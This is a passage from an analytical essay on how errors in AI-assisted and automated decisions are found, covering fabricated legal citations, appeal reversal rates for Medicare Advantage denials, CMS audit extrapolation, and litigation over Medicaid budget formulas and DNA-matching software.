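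Charlotin's database is the main source of figures on fabricated citations in court. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It excludes mere allegations, apart from a few cases that Charlotin includes at his discretion. The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by November 23. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people who represented themselves.

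The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. In April, Charlotin told OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that the rate was still increasing. He attributes most of the decline since then to better AI models and tools.

He may be right, but the latest quarters are probably incomplete. Vaquill AI, a legal software company, counted 2,184 cases in the database as of October 10. The database therefore grew by 150 cases over the next six weeks, even though it had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least some of the additions must have been older decisions. A fall in recorded cases could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot. A lawyer who cites a real case for a point it doesn't support is much less likely to end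 up in the database than one who cites a case that doesn't exist.

The database has columns for the court, the party who used AI, the type of error and the penalty, but none for who found the error. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* says that opposing counsel often point out the errors and that judges sometimes discover them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that opposing counsel caught the false citations in an appeal known as *LeTennier*. In the Delaware case covered by Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the court found the errors.

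| Case | Who found the false citations | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Opposing counsel, then the court | $5,000 fine and letters to the judges named |
| *Noland* (2025) | The appeals court | $10,000 fine; no fees for the side that hadn't noticed |
| *LeTennier* | Opposing counsel | $5,000 fine, plus $2,500 each from lawyer and client for a frivolous appeal |
| *Flycatcher* (2025–26) | A co-defendant's lawyer, and once the judge | Default judgment, then nearly $39,000 in fees |
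| Delaware case | The court | $3,000 sanctions against two of three lawyers |

These cases were well publicised, so they can't show how often friendly or hostile readers find fabricated citations. Other cases have brought larger penalties. OPB reported that a federal court had ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs in March 2026, which may have been a record at the time.

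More fundamentally, the database contains only errors that someone caught. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio warns that the true number is almost certainly higher, and that many of those lawsuits involved no AI.

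The ratio depends on both how common fabricated citations are and how often someone catches them. If one lawsuit in 10,000 contained some, there would be 4,000 such lawsuits, and courts would have exposed about 24% of them in the 955 documented cases. If one in a hundred did, there would be 400,000, and courts would have exposed about 0.24%. The database is compatible with both rates. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered", but that is a judgment about documented cases, and the count doesn't show how many others went undetected.

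Drawing a random sample of briefs, looking up every citation, and checking which of the false ones anybody had reported could settle the matter. No published study appears to have done this. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) describes the closest work, an analysis of complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from four state courts. The researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. They were measuring whether AI wrote the text, not whether its citations were real. Even authorship was difficult to measure, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

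Liu and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence. While testing software on federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had tools like ChatGPT, they came across more than ten human citation errors. Opponents may have noticed these errors and ignored them, since pointing out a mistyped page number rarely helps anyone win. Still, errors do survive in documents that hostile lawyers had every opportunity to check.

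The evidence doesn't establish that hostile readers catch a larger share of fabricated citations than friendly ones do. For science, d is estimated at roughly 15% to 21% per stage, but there is no comparable figure for courts. The consequences clearly differ, though. A fabricated reference that a journal misses usually does its author no harm, while one that opposing counsel finds can cost thousands of dollars or lose the case.

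### Checking before filing

A law firm can reduce the number of errors its opponents might find, even though it can't control how hard they look. How much checking a draft needs depends on the tool that produced it. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate was around 25% for early models and fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

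Both later rates are far above the 0.5% in the imaginary 40-claim brief. If errors were independent and nobody checked the draft, a brief with 40 citations would contain at least one fake 39% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and 93% of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. Both models were defaults for free ChatGPT users, and OpenAI has since replaced them. Newer models in the test also cited more cases per document and more obscure ones, so a careful lawyer had more to look up.

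In an early test, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though these tools search a collection of real cases before they answer, which should make them more reliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites this result from their 2025 article. The figures describe products from 2024 and aren't comparable with the ChatGPT rates, because the Stanford team scored whole answers to legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source didn't support it, even when every case in it existed. The newer results from Liu and colleagues cover general chatbots, so they don't show how much legal research tools have improved.

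Software can also check a finished draft. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 passages, most of them from real appeal briefs, after inserting errors into half of the passages. The errors ranged from nonexistent cases to real cases with a distorted holding, meaning the point of law that the court decided. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors in the test portion, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct.

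In the imaginary brief, a check that removes 84.4% of errors would cut the chance that a thorough opponent finds one from 18% to 3%. A check that removes 62.8% would cut it to 7%. Nearly all the flags on the brief would be false alarms, because only one in 200 of its citations contains an error, compared with about a quarter in the test passages. If each system flagged genuine citations as often as it did in the test, a lawyer would have to look into about 16 false alarms from GPT-5 or about three from Opus 4.8. That would take a lawyer with a legal database at most an hour or two and cost much less than the penalties.

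Software finds some errors more easily than others. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of real cases that were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25%. Performance on full briefs could be worse, because the test passages contained a median of two citations each, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000.

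Reference checkers for scientific papers have the same weakness. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. RefChecker caught the most, 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 of the faulty ones. An editor who used such a tool on every submission would spend most of her time confirming that real works exist, which may help explain why so few journals catch fakes.

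An automatic check is of little use if the person who runs it treats the result as final. Feldman told the court that AI programs had reviewed his brief in three rounds, and that one of them must have introduced the false citations. Failla didn't believe him, and added that he would have broken the rules even if his account were true, because he had cited cases without reading them. He had complained that he could no longer afford a commercial legal database, but he admitted that he could have used one at a bar association library. Hicks also describes several free tools from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, that compare citations with real court records.

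Being caught once doesn't reliably make people check their citations, either. Feldman filed two more false citations after MacMull had exposed the first batch, one of them in the document meant to explain what had gone wrong. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a brief with fake cases and then a corrected version that contained more of them, according to Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026). By then their opponents and the judge had every reason to look up each citation, so any remaining fake was far more likely to be found than before.

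## Appeals and audits: which automated decisions get checked

A legal brief always goes to an opposing lawyer, but most decisions that insurers and government agencies make with software never get a hostile reader. The decisions that do get checked are mainly selected through appeals or audits. In an appeal, the person affected asks for a decision to be reviewed. In an audit, an inspector picks decisions to review, either at random or because a risk score suggests that something is wrong. Appeals and audits find different errors, and only some audits give a fair estimate of how many errors remain.

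### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare Advantage is private health insurance that the US government pays for, mostly for people over 65. Its insurers decide how long to cover post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after an operation. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth, whose nH Predict software estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing her with past patients.

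In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off coverage. According to their complaint, more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, UnitedHealth could profit from a very inaccurate tool because hardly anyone challenged its results.

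UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict doesn't decide coverage, and no court has yet ruled on whether it does. The answer may not be a simple yes or no, because a doctor could sign every denial and still almost never depart from the software's estimate.

Judge John Tunheim held that federal law overrides several of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore win by showing that software made those decisions, without showing that any estimate was inaccurate.

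That question determined what they could inspect. *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), an order from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dated March 9, 2026, gave UnitedHealth 21 days to hand over a large set of internal documents. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted the plaintiffs:

- documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict, including its goals, its expected benefits and whether its makers meant it to supplant doctors
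- the names of the people who developed it, and of those who trained staff to use it
- the savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth
- records of government investigations into its use of AI for these claims
- the membership of its internal AI Review Board, and the board's documents on nH Predict
- records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend post-acute care

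Some of these documents go back to 2017, although UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019. Elkins wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare the company's practices before and after that date.

She refused the plaintiffs the tool's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines because she wasn't persuaded that these were relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may not have lost much in this dispute, since an email telling staff to stick to the tool's estimate would be better evidence of who made the decisions than the code that produced the estimate.

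Elkins also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but a higher denial rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong denials. UnitedHealth also brought in the contractor and the software together, so it's hard to attribute the increase to the software alone.

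The case is still far from a verdict. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a late defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can block lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), expert reports were then weeks away. Motions on class certification, which decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected, were due after that. One measure of damages the plaintiffs propose is the extra premium members paid for doctors' reviews they allegedly didn't get. This measure would not depend on whether a member had appealed.

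### What a reversal rate measures

The *reversal rate* is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer overturns. Suppose, using the complaint's percentages in round numbers, that an insurer issues 1,000,000 denials, patients appeal 2,000 of them, and 1,800 of the appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%, but the share of all denials that were wrong is unknown because nobody has checked the other 998,000. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, that share could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

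In general, if people appeal a share a of denials and the reversal rate is r, the share of denials that were wrong lies between

ar and 1 − a(1 − r)

The true share of denials that were wrong depends on how much more likely wrongly denied patients are to appeal than rightly denied ones. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, the appeals are a representative sample and 90% of all denials were wrong. If only 10% were wrong, then 1.8% of wrongly denied patients appealed and about 0.02% of the others did, a ratio of 81 to 1. Patients and their doctors can often tell when a denial is mistaken, so the ratio is probably well above one, but the complaint's two percentages aren't enough to calculate it.

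As with fabricated citations in court, the number of reversals depends on both the error rate and the chance that someone successfully contests an error. An insurer with a 1% error rate, where 18% of wrongly denied patients win a reversal, would record 1,800 reversals per million decisions. So would an insurer with a 90% error rate where 0.2% of wrongly denied patients win one.

Appeal rates across Medicare Advantage are higher than the complaint's figure. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers at least partly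 overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. The figures cover every kind of treatment and don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't, so they don't directly test the allegations about nH Predict.

The table applies the formula to several of KFF's figures. The range assumes that every appeal was decided correctly.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share wrong |
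|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken* complaint, in round numbers | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5% to 86% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1% to 99% |

Even where people appealed almost a fifth of denials, the range of possible error rates spans 80 percentage points. The lower end may itself be too high. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the required documents, in which case the insurer decided correctly on the file it had.

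The newest reversal figures are from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In 2025 six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The earlier figure of 80.7% covered all insurers and included urgent requests, so the drop doesn't show that insurers have become more accurate. The new rules require insurers to publish percentages but not counts, so the 2025 data don't show how many people appealed.

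### Why disputed decisions are unusual

Legal scholars faced the same problem when they tried to learn about the law from trial results. In the classic account, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein observed that most disputes settle and asked which ones go to trial.

Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000, and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more in total than settling. If the plaintiff puts his chance of winning at 90% and the defendant puts it at 85%, they disagree by only $5,000 about what the case is worth, so both can do better by settling. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. Disagreements that large are rare when the facts clearly favour one side, and most of them occur in close cases.

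The trials are therefore mostly close cases. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as both sides' estimates become more accurate. This holds whether most of the underlying disputes favour plaintiffs or defendants, so a 50% win rate is very weak evidence about the disputes that settled.

Medicare Advantage reversal rates are well above half, mainly because a first appeal works differently from a trial. The patient and the insurer haven't negotiated beforehand, and the insurer reviews its own decision, so a reversal is closer to a settlement than to a loss in court. The patient also usually has more at stake than the insurer, and Priest and Klein expected the side with more at stake to win more than half the time.

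The share of appeals that succeed depends on who chooses to appeal and what happens if the appeal fails, as well as on how good the original decisions were. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In Medicaid managed care (private plans in the public programme for people on low incomes) and in the federal marketplace for individual insurance, this review isn't automatic. The reversal rates there in 2025 were 47% and 43%, against 67% in Medicare Advantage. KFF cites the US health department's inspector general, who suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine their own denials more carefully. If that's correct, the higher reversal rate is partly due to better correction of errors rather than worse initial decisions.

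The appeal rate doesn't reliably show how selective the appeals were. In traditional Medicare, people appealed few denials of medical equipment and won most of those appeals, while they appealed many denials of ambulance transport and usually lost. This is the pattern to expect if only the strongest cases go forward when appeals are rare. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest reversal rate.

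### Extrapolating from a sample

An auditor who picks decisions at random doesn't have this problem. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to prepare 100,000 claims a year for a public insurer. An auditor draws 200 of them at random and finds that ten, or 5%, are overpaid by $1,000 each. Those overpayments total only $10,000, but she can *extrapolate*, meaning she applies the sample's result to all the claims. Five percent of 100,000 claims is 5,000, so she demands $5 million.

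For the hospital group, the average error rate matters much more here than the worst case. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 4% would cut the expected demand by $1 million. Eliminating one unusual overpayment of $100,000 would make almost no difference, because that claim has only a 0.2% chance of being sampled. An attacker who chooses the inputs would care more about the worst case than the average error rate.

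Even with a sample of 200, the 90% confidence interval for the total overpayment in this example runs from about $2.5 million to $7.5 million. An audit rule has to specify whether the auditor can demand the middle of that range, the bottom of it, or nothing.

In Medicare Advantage, the government pays insurers more for sicker members, based on diagnoses the insurers report, so insurers have a financial reason to report more diagnoses. In an audit, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, asks an insurer for medical records to support the diagnoses of a sample of its members.

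CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) combines risk-based and random selection. Two statistical models predict how much each member's recorded level of sickness would fall in an audit. CMS then randomly draws between 35 and 200 members from those whom at least one model places in the top quarter, with larger samples for larger contracts.

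Because of the first step, CMS extrapolates only to the high-risk group, not to all of an insurer's members. Suppose that group makes up a quarter of the members, and 15% of the group have unsupported diagnoses, compared with 3% of the rest. The overall rate is 6%, so applying 15% to everyone would give a figure two and a half times the true rate. This kind of audit finds more errors per file than a random one, but it doesn't measure the insurer's overall error rate.

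CMS demands the middle of the range, but only if the bottom of the 90% confidence interval is above zero. It calculates the bottom as

m − t√((1 − n/N)s²/n)

where m is the average overstatement in the sample, s² is its variance, n is the number of members sampled, N is the number in the high-risk group, and t is a multiplier of about 1.7. CMS works with scores for how sick members are and converts them to money afterwards, but the rule has the same effect if applied directly to dollars.

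One more error in an audit sample can greatly increase what an insurer owes. Suppose a small insurer has 1,000 members in the high-risk group and CMS samples 35. If CMS overpaid the insurer by $1,000 for each of two sampled members, the bottom of the confidence interval is slightly below zero, so the insurer owes only that $2,000. If CMS overpaid for three, the bottom is slightly above zero, and the insurer owes about $86,000, the estimated overpayment for the whole group.

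These audits also look mainly for overpayments to the insurer. If the records show that an insurer missed a diagnosis, CMS may count that against an overpayment in some cases, but it never pays the insurer more as a result of the audit. Appeals are one-sided too, but they reveal decisions that were too harsh on the claimant.

### AI in the audits, and a rule that courts struck down

In a January memo to insurers, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, Ferraina (2026) said CMS still intended to buy an AI tool to help its medical coders, who review records to check which diagnoses they support. Human coders would make every decision that could lead to a demand for repayment, and CMS would test the tool fully before using it. Software already strongly influences the audits, though, because CMS's prediction models determine whose records the coders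 see. An error by those models would mostly cost the government money, by directing coders to the wrong members.

According to Ferraina, federal estimates put overpayments from unsupported diagnoses at about $17 billion a year, and completed audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayment rates of 5% to 8%. But CMS's last significant recovery was for payments made in 2007.

CMS (2023) issued a rule that allowed it to extrapolate in audits of payments from 2018 onwards. Healthcare Dive reports that the government expected to recover about $4.7 billion more over ten years. Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, sued, and in September 2025 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, struck the rule down. The actuarial firm Milliman notes that he did so on procedural grounds, without addressing the rule's substance.

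The government appealed in November 2025. Georgetown Law's page on the appeal, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*, lists briefs from both sides up to late May 2026, and the appeal was still pending when CMS published its new instructions at the end of August. CMS designed the 2024 audits so it can calculate extrapolated amounts. For now it will collect only the overpayments for members in the sample, but it reserves the right to collect the rest later if the law allows.

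In the hospital example, a 5% error rate costs the group $5 million with extrapolation but only $10,000 without it, which makes the audit 500 times less rewarding. The auditor has the same motive and access in both cases and finds the same errors. Without extrapolation, cutting the error rate by one percentage point would save the group about $2,000, which wouldn't pay for much work on the software.

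Insurers still face other auditors. In September 2026 the health department's inspector general accused one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan of frequently exaggerating how sick their members were. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, puts the resulting overpayments at almost $180 million over two years.

Insurers can also appeal an audit's findings within 60 days, according to CMS's *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers* (2026). Humana had the money to challenge the audit method itself in court.

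### A tax adviser asks whether AI was involved

People under investigation by a tax authority may not know whether AI played a part. In Britain, companies can claim tax relief for research and development, and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), checks the claims. Azets, an accountancy firm, says some people who dealt with HMRC suspected its staff were using AI to write the letters that open an enquiry.

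In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, an adviser who specialises in these claims, made a freedom-of-information request about the compliance team's use of language models such as ChatGPT. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it on the grounds that releasing it could harm tax collection. HMRC later refused to confirm or deny that it held any.

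The Information Commissioner, who oversees such requests, sided with HMRC. Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, representing himself, and won on August 2, 2025 (*Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*). Ross Martin, a UK tax website, quotes the tribunal's reasoning that HMRC's refusal to confirm or deny reinforced the belief that it was using AI. One worry was that individual officers were using it without authorisation, which would undermine taxpayers' trust. The tribunal gave HMRC until September 18 to comply. Azets says HMRC's response showed that its plans for AI include the research-credit team, but HMRC gave no details of how it limits informal use by caseworkers.

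The tribunal did not find that HMRC had used AI on any claim, and Elsbury wasn't disputing his own tax bill. He needed 20 months and a tribunal hearing to establish that HMRC had to answer the question. A company that receives a mistaken letter can correct the facts in it without knowing who or what wrote it, but it needs to know that software was involved before it can argue that no human officer read its claim properly.

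### Errors that nobody contests

About 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 went unappealed. If these were only a quarter as likely to be wrong as the appealed ones, or about 20%, some 730,000 of them would still be wrong, roughly twice as many as the insurers reversed. Some of those patients would have paid for the treatment themselves, and others would have gone without it.

A patient who is wrongly denied care may be too ill to appeal, may not know that she can, or may need the care before an appeal could finish. The insurer's data doesn't include her reasons, and a wrong denial that she didn't appeal looks the same there as a right one. Engineers who judge or retrain a system by its reversals will count her case as a success. They will also misread changes in the number of reversals. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose by about half between 2019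 and 2024, which would have increased reversals by about half even if the decisions had been no better or worse. If an insurer made its appeal form harder to find, reversals would fall and its software would appear to have improved.

Payment audits won't find these patients either, because they check whether the government overpaid an insurer, not whether the insurer refused care it should have covered. Finding them requires experts to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The health department's inspector general did this for a 2022 report on 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Reviewers examined 250 prior-authorization denials from one week in June 2019 and concluded that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

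Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials that same year, but that rate overstates the error rate among all denials about sixfold. Patients appealed only 7.5% of denials, so insurers reversed about 6% of all denials. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, appeals fixed a little under half of the wrong denials. The true share was probably lower, because some of the reversed denials were for requests that had only lacked paperwork.

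## What opponents learn from source code and internal documents

An expert can check a denied medical claim against the patient's file and the coverage rules. Many automated decisions can't be checked this way. If a formula gives a disabled woman 32 hours of home care a week, neither she nor a reviewer can tell from that number whether she should have got 40. To find out, they need the formula, the data behind it or the code that runs it.

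A fault in a formula also affects everyone whose case meets the same condition. While claimants see only their own letters, the probability d of detecting such a fault can be close to zero. Once one opponent obtains the code, d can rise to nearly one for hundreds of decisions at once.

### A budget formula in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. The federal district court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong* describes how the state set each person's annual budget. An assessor interviewed the participant and a relative or guardian, filled in a form of about six pages, and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. For a woman known as K.C., the fixed amount in 2011–12 was $24,476.75.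 The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments. Even if she had seen every line of this calculation, she couldn't have told whether $3,190.68 was the right deduction.

The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* says that when participants asked why their budgets had fallen, the state refused to disclose its formulas and called them "trade secrets". The ACLU represented the participants in the lawsuit, which forced the state to reveal how it had built the tool.

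The state had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others contained incomplete or unbelievable entries, such as a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. Judge B. Lynn Winmill put the unused share at 66%, which is roughly right excluding the first 1,300 records, but the share rises to 79% when they are included.

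The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant result. That holds only if the missing records resembled the others, and the state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented. Winmill also took the known errors as a sign of unknown ones. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but its officials estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or about 360 to 540 of the 3,600 people in the programme.

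In earlier years, staff had reviewed some budgets by hand and raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the state then abolished this review. Because staff reviewed only some budgets, the 62% doesn't show that most budgets were too low, and the state never checked how many were. A programme manager testified that the state had planned regular tests of the tool, but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. Test results can become evidence for the other side, which may explain the advice. Without regular tests, the tool's errors were even less likely to be found unless an opponent looked for them.

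In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their benefits. He gave the state 90 days to submit four plans:

- to improve the tool and test it regularly
- to define "health and safety", the undefined standard that participants had to meet to get a higher budget
- to make sure that everyone who appealed had a suitable person to help
- to let participants use the scoring pages of a copyrighted questionnaire at their hearings

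The questionnaire's publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn which answers to give. Winmill accepted that the concerns were real but thought a protective order, which restricts who may see material and how they may use it, could address most of them. The assessors copied scores by hand from 13 pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Without those pages, a participant couldn't prove a copying mistake. In a separate settlement, the state agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget-setting models and tools.

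Winmill also awarded the plaintiffs about $400,000 in legal fees for four years of work. The state wanted to delay paying for their investigation of the tool, but he held that understanding the tool had been crucial to their case. The award was small compared with the $30 million a year in benefits that the ACLU says an earlier injunction restored, and it came to about $111 per participant. Hardly any participant could have paid for the investigation alone.

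### A missing diagnosis in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled or frail elderly person would get from Medicaid. Then the state replaced their judgement with a formula. *ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who fought the change, describes how the formula worked. A nurse asked more than 280 questions, and software used the answers to put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set those hours. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they couldn't explain the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could.

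A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. That alone doesn't show that the formula was wrong, because the nurses might have been too generous or inconsistent. Evidence of an error came from a federal trial that year, when the formula's founder calculated one client's result and it didn't match the result from the state's software. According to The Markup (2020), the litigation revealed that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

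Appeals had not exposed the fault. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, says that only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, mostly on procedural grounds. The formula's creator, Brant Fries, later estimated that leaving out diabetes had hurt about 19% of recipients, although he disputed that the omission was an error. If the same share applied to the 196, about 37 of them had a good argument that they didn't know about. Hearing officers could see the nurse's answers, which recorded the diagnosis correctly, but they would have had to notice that the software ignored it.

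The recipients' main court victories concerned what the state had told them, not whether it gave them the right number of hours. In the federal case, the U.S. District Court's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* records that one recipient, Ethel Jacobs, won her claims of inadequate notice but lost her claims that the state lacked ascertainable standards. A group of recipients then sued in state court, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours.

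In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, found that the state had not given the public proper notice of the new formula. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he barred it from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule correctly. The department issued an emergency rule, and within about a week Griffen held it in contempt, Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2019 that the state's Supreme Court had overturned the contempt order. By then the state had switched to a different assessment tool, introduced in January 2019 according to *Elder v. Putnam*. A department that loses a case over public notice can give proper notice and keep the formula, so opponents may also need to find the coding error to get a lasting change in the result.

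### What DNA-matching software computes

A gun may carry traces of DNA from several people, some of them too faint to read reliably. When analysts can't separate the profiles themselves, laboratories use software to compare two explanations of the mixture. The result is a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the laboratory data, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the mixture, and Hd is the alternative that an unknown, unrelated person did. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and one below 1 supports the defence. In the New York case *People v Burrus*, for example, the software calculated that a fingernail sample was about 476 million times more probable if the defendant had contributed to it.

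Nobody can check the size of such a ratio against a known answer. In a test mixture, scientists know who contributed, so they can check whether the ratio falls on the correct side of 1, but not whether it should have been 476 million or 4 million. Confidence in the number therefore depends on the method and on whether the software implements it correctly.

New York City's medical examiner built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and began using it in April 2011. The office refused for years to let defence experts inspect the code, even under a protective order, until a federal judge ordered it to in 2016. The experts found an undisclosed function. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, explains that the office had taken FST offline soon after its launch and brought it back in June 2011 with changes, including this function. It discarded a location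 on the genome whenever the frequencies of the variants detected there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations.

FST multiplied the ratios from up to 15 locations, so discarding one could change the result a great deal. Suppose three locations give ratios of 8, 10 and 0.05. Their product is 4, which the laboratory would have described as "limited" support for the prosecution. Without the third location, which favors the defense, the product is 80, or "moderate" support. The report to the court would not have mentioned the missing location.

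Matthews and colleagues ran FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the office's own validation study. The function discarded data in 104 of them, or 23.7%. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. In five of these, FST reported a false match only with the function.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards falsely including innocent people, but their tables of results by strength of support suggest a weaker effect. Some false matches disappeared and others appeared, and the total was 23 with or without the function. This suggests the function made little difference to the overall rate of false matches but could change the result for a particular defendant. Some of the researchers had worked for the defence in FST cases, but *Clarification of the facts around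 locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) also describes a function that ignores a location.

The office had used FST in about 1,350 cases before replacing it with a newer tool in early 2017. When a judge unsealed the code that October, the office's lawyer said it would continue to defend the program and the science behind it, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017).

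### Reading the code or testing the program

Police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett in 2017 after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Some of the DNA from guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis. The prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask, and his lawyers asked for the software's source code.

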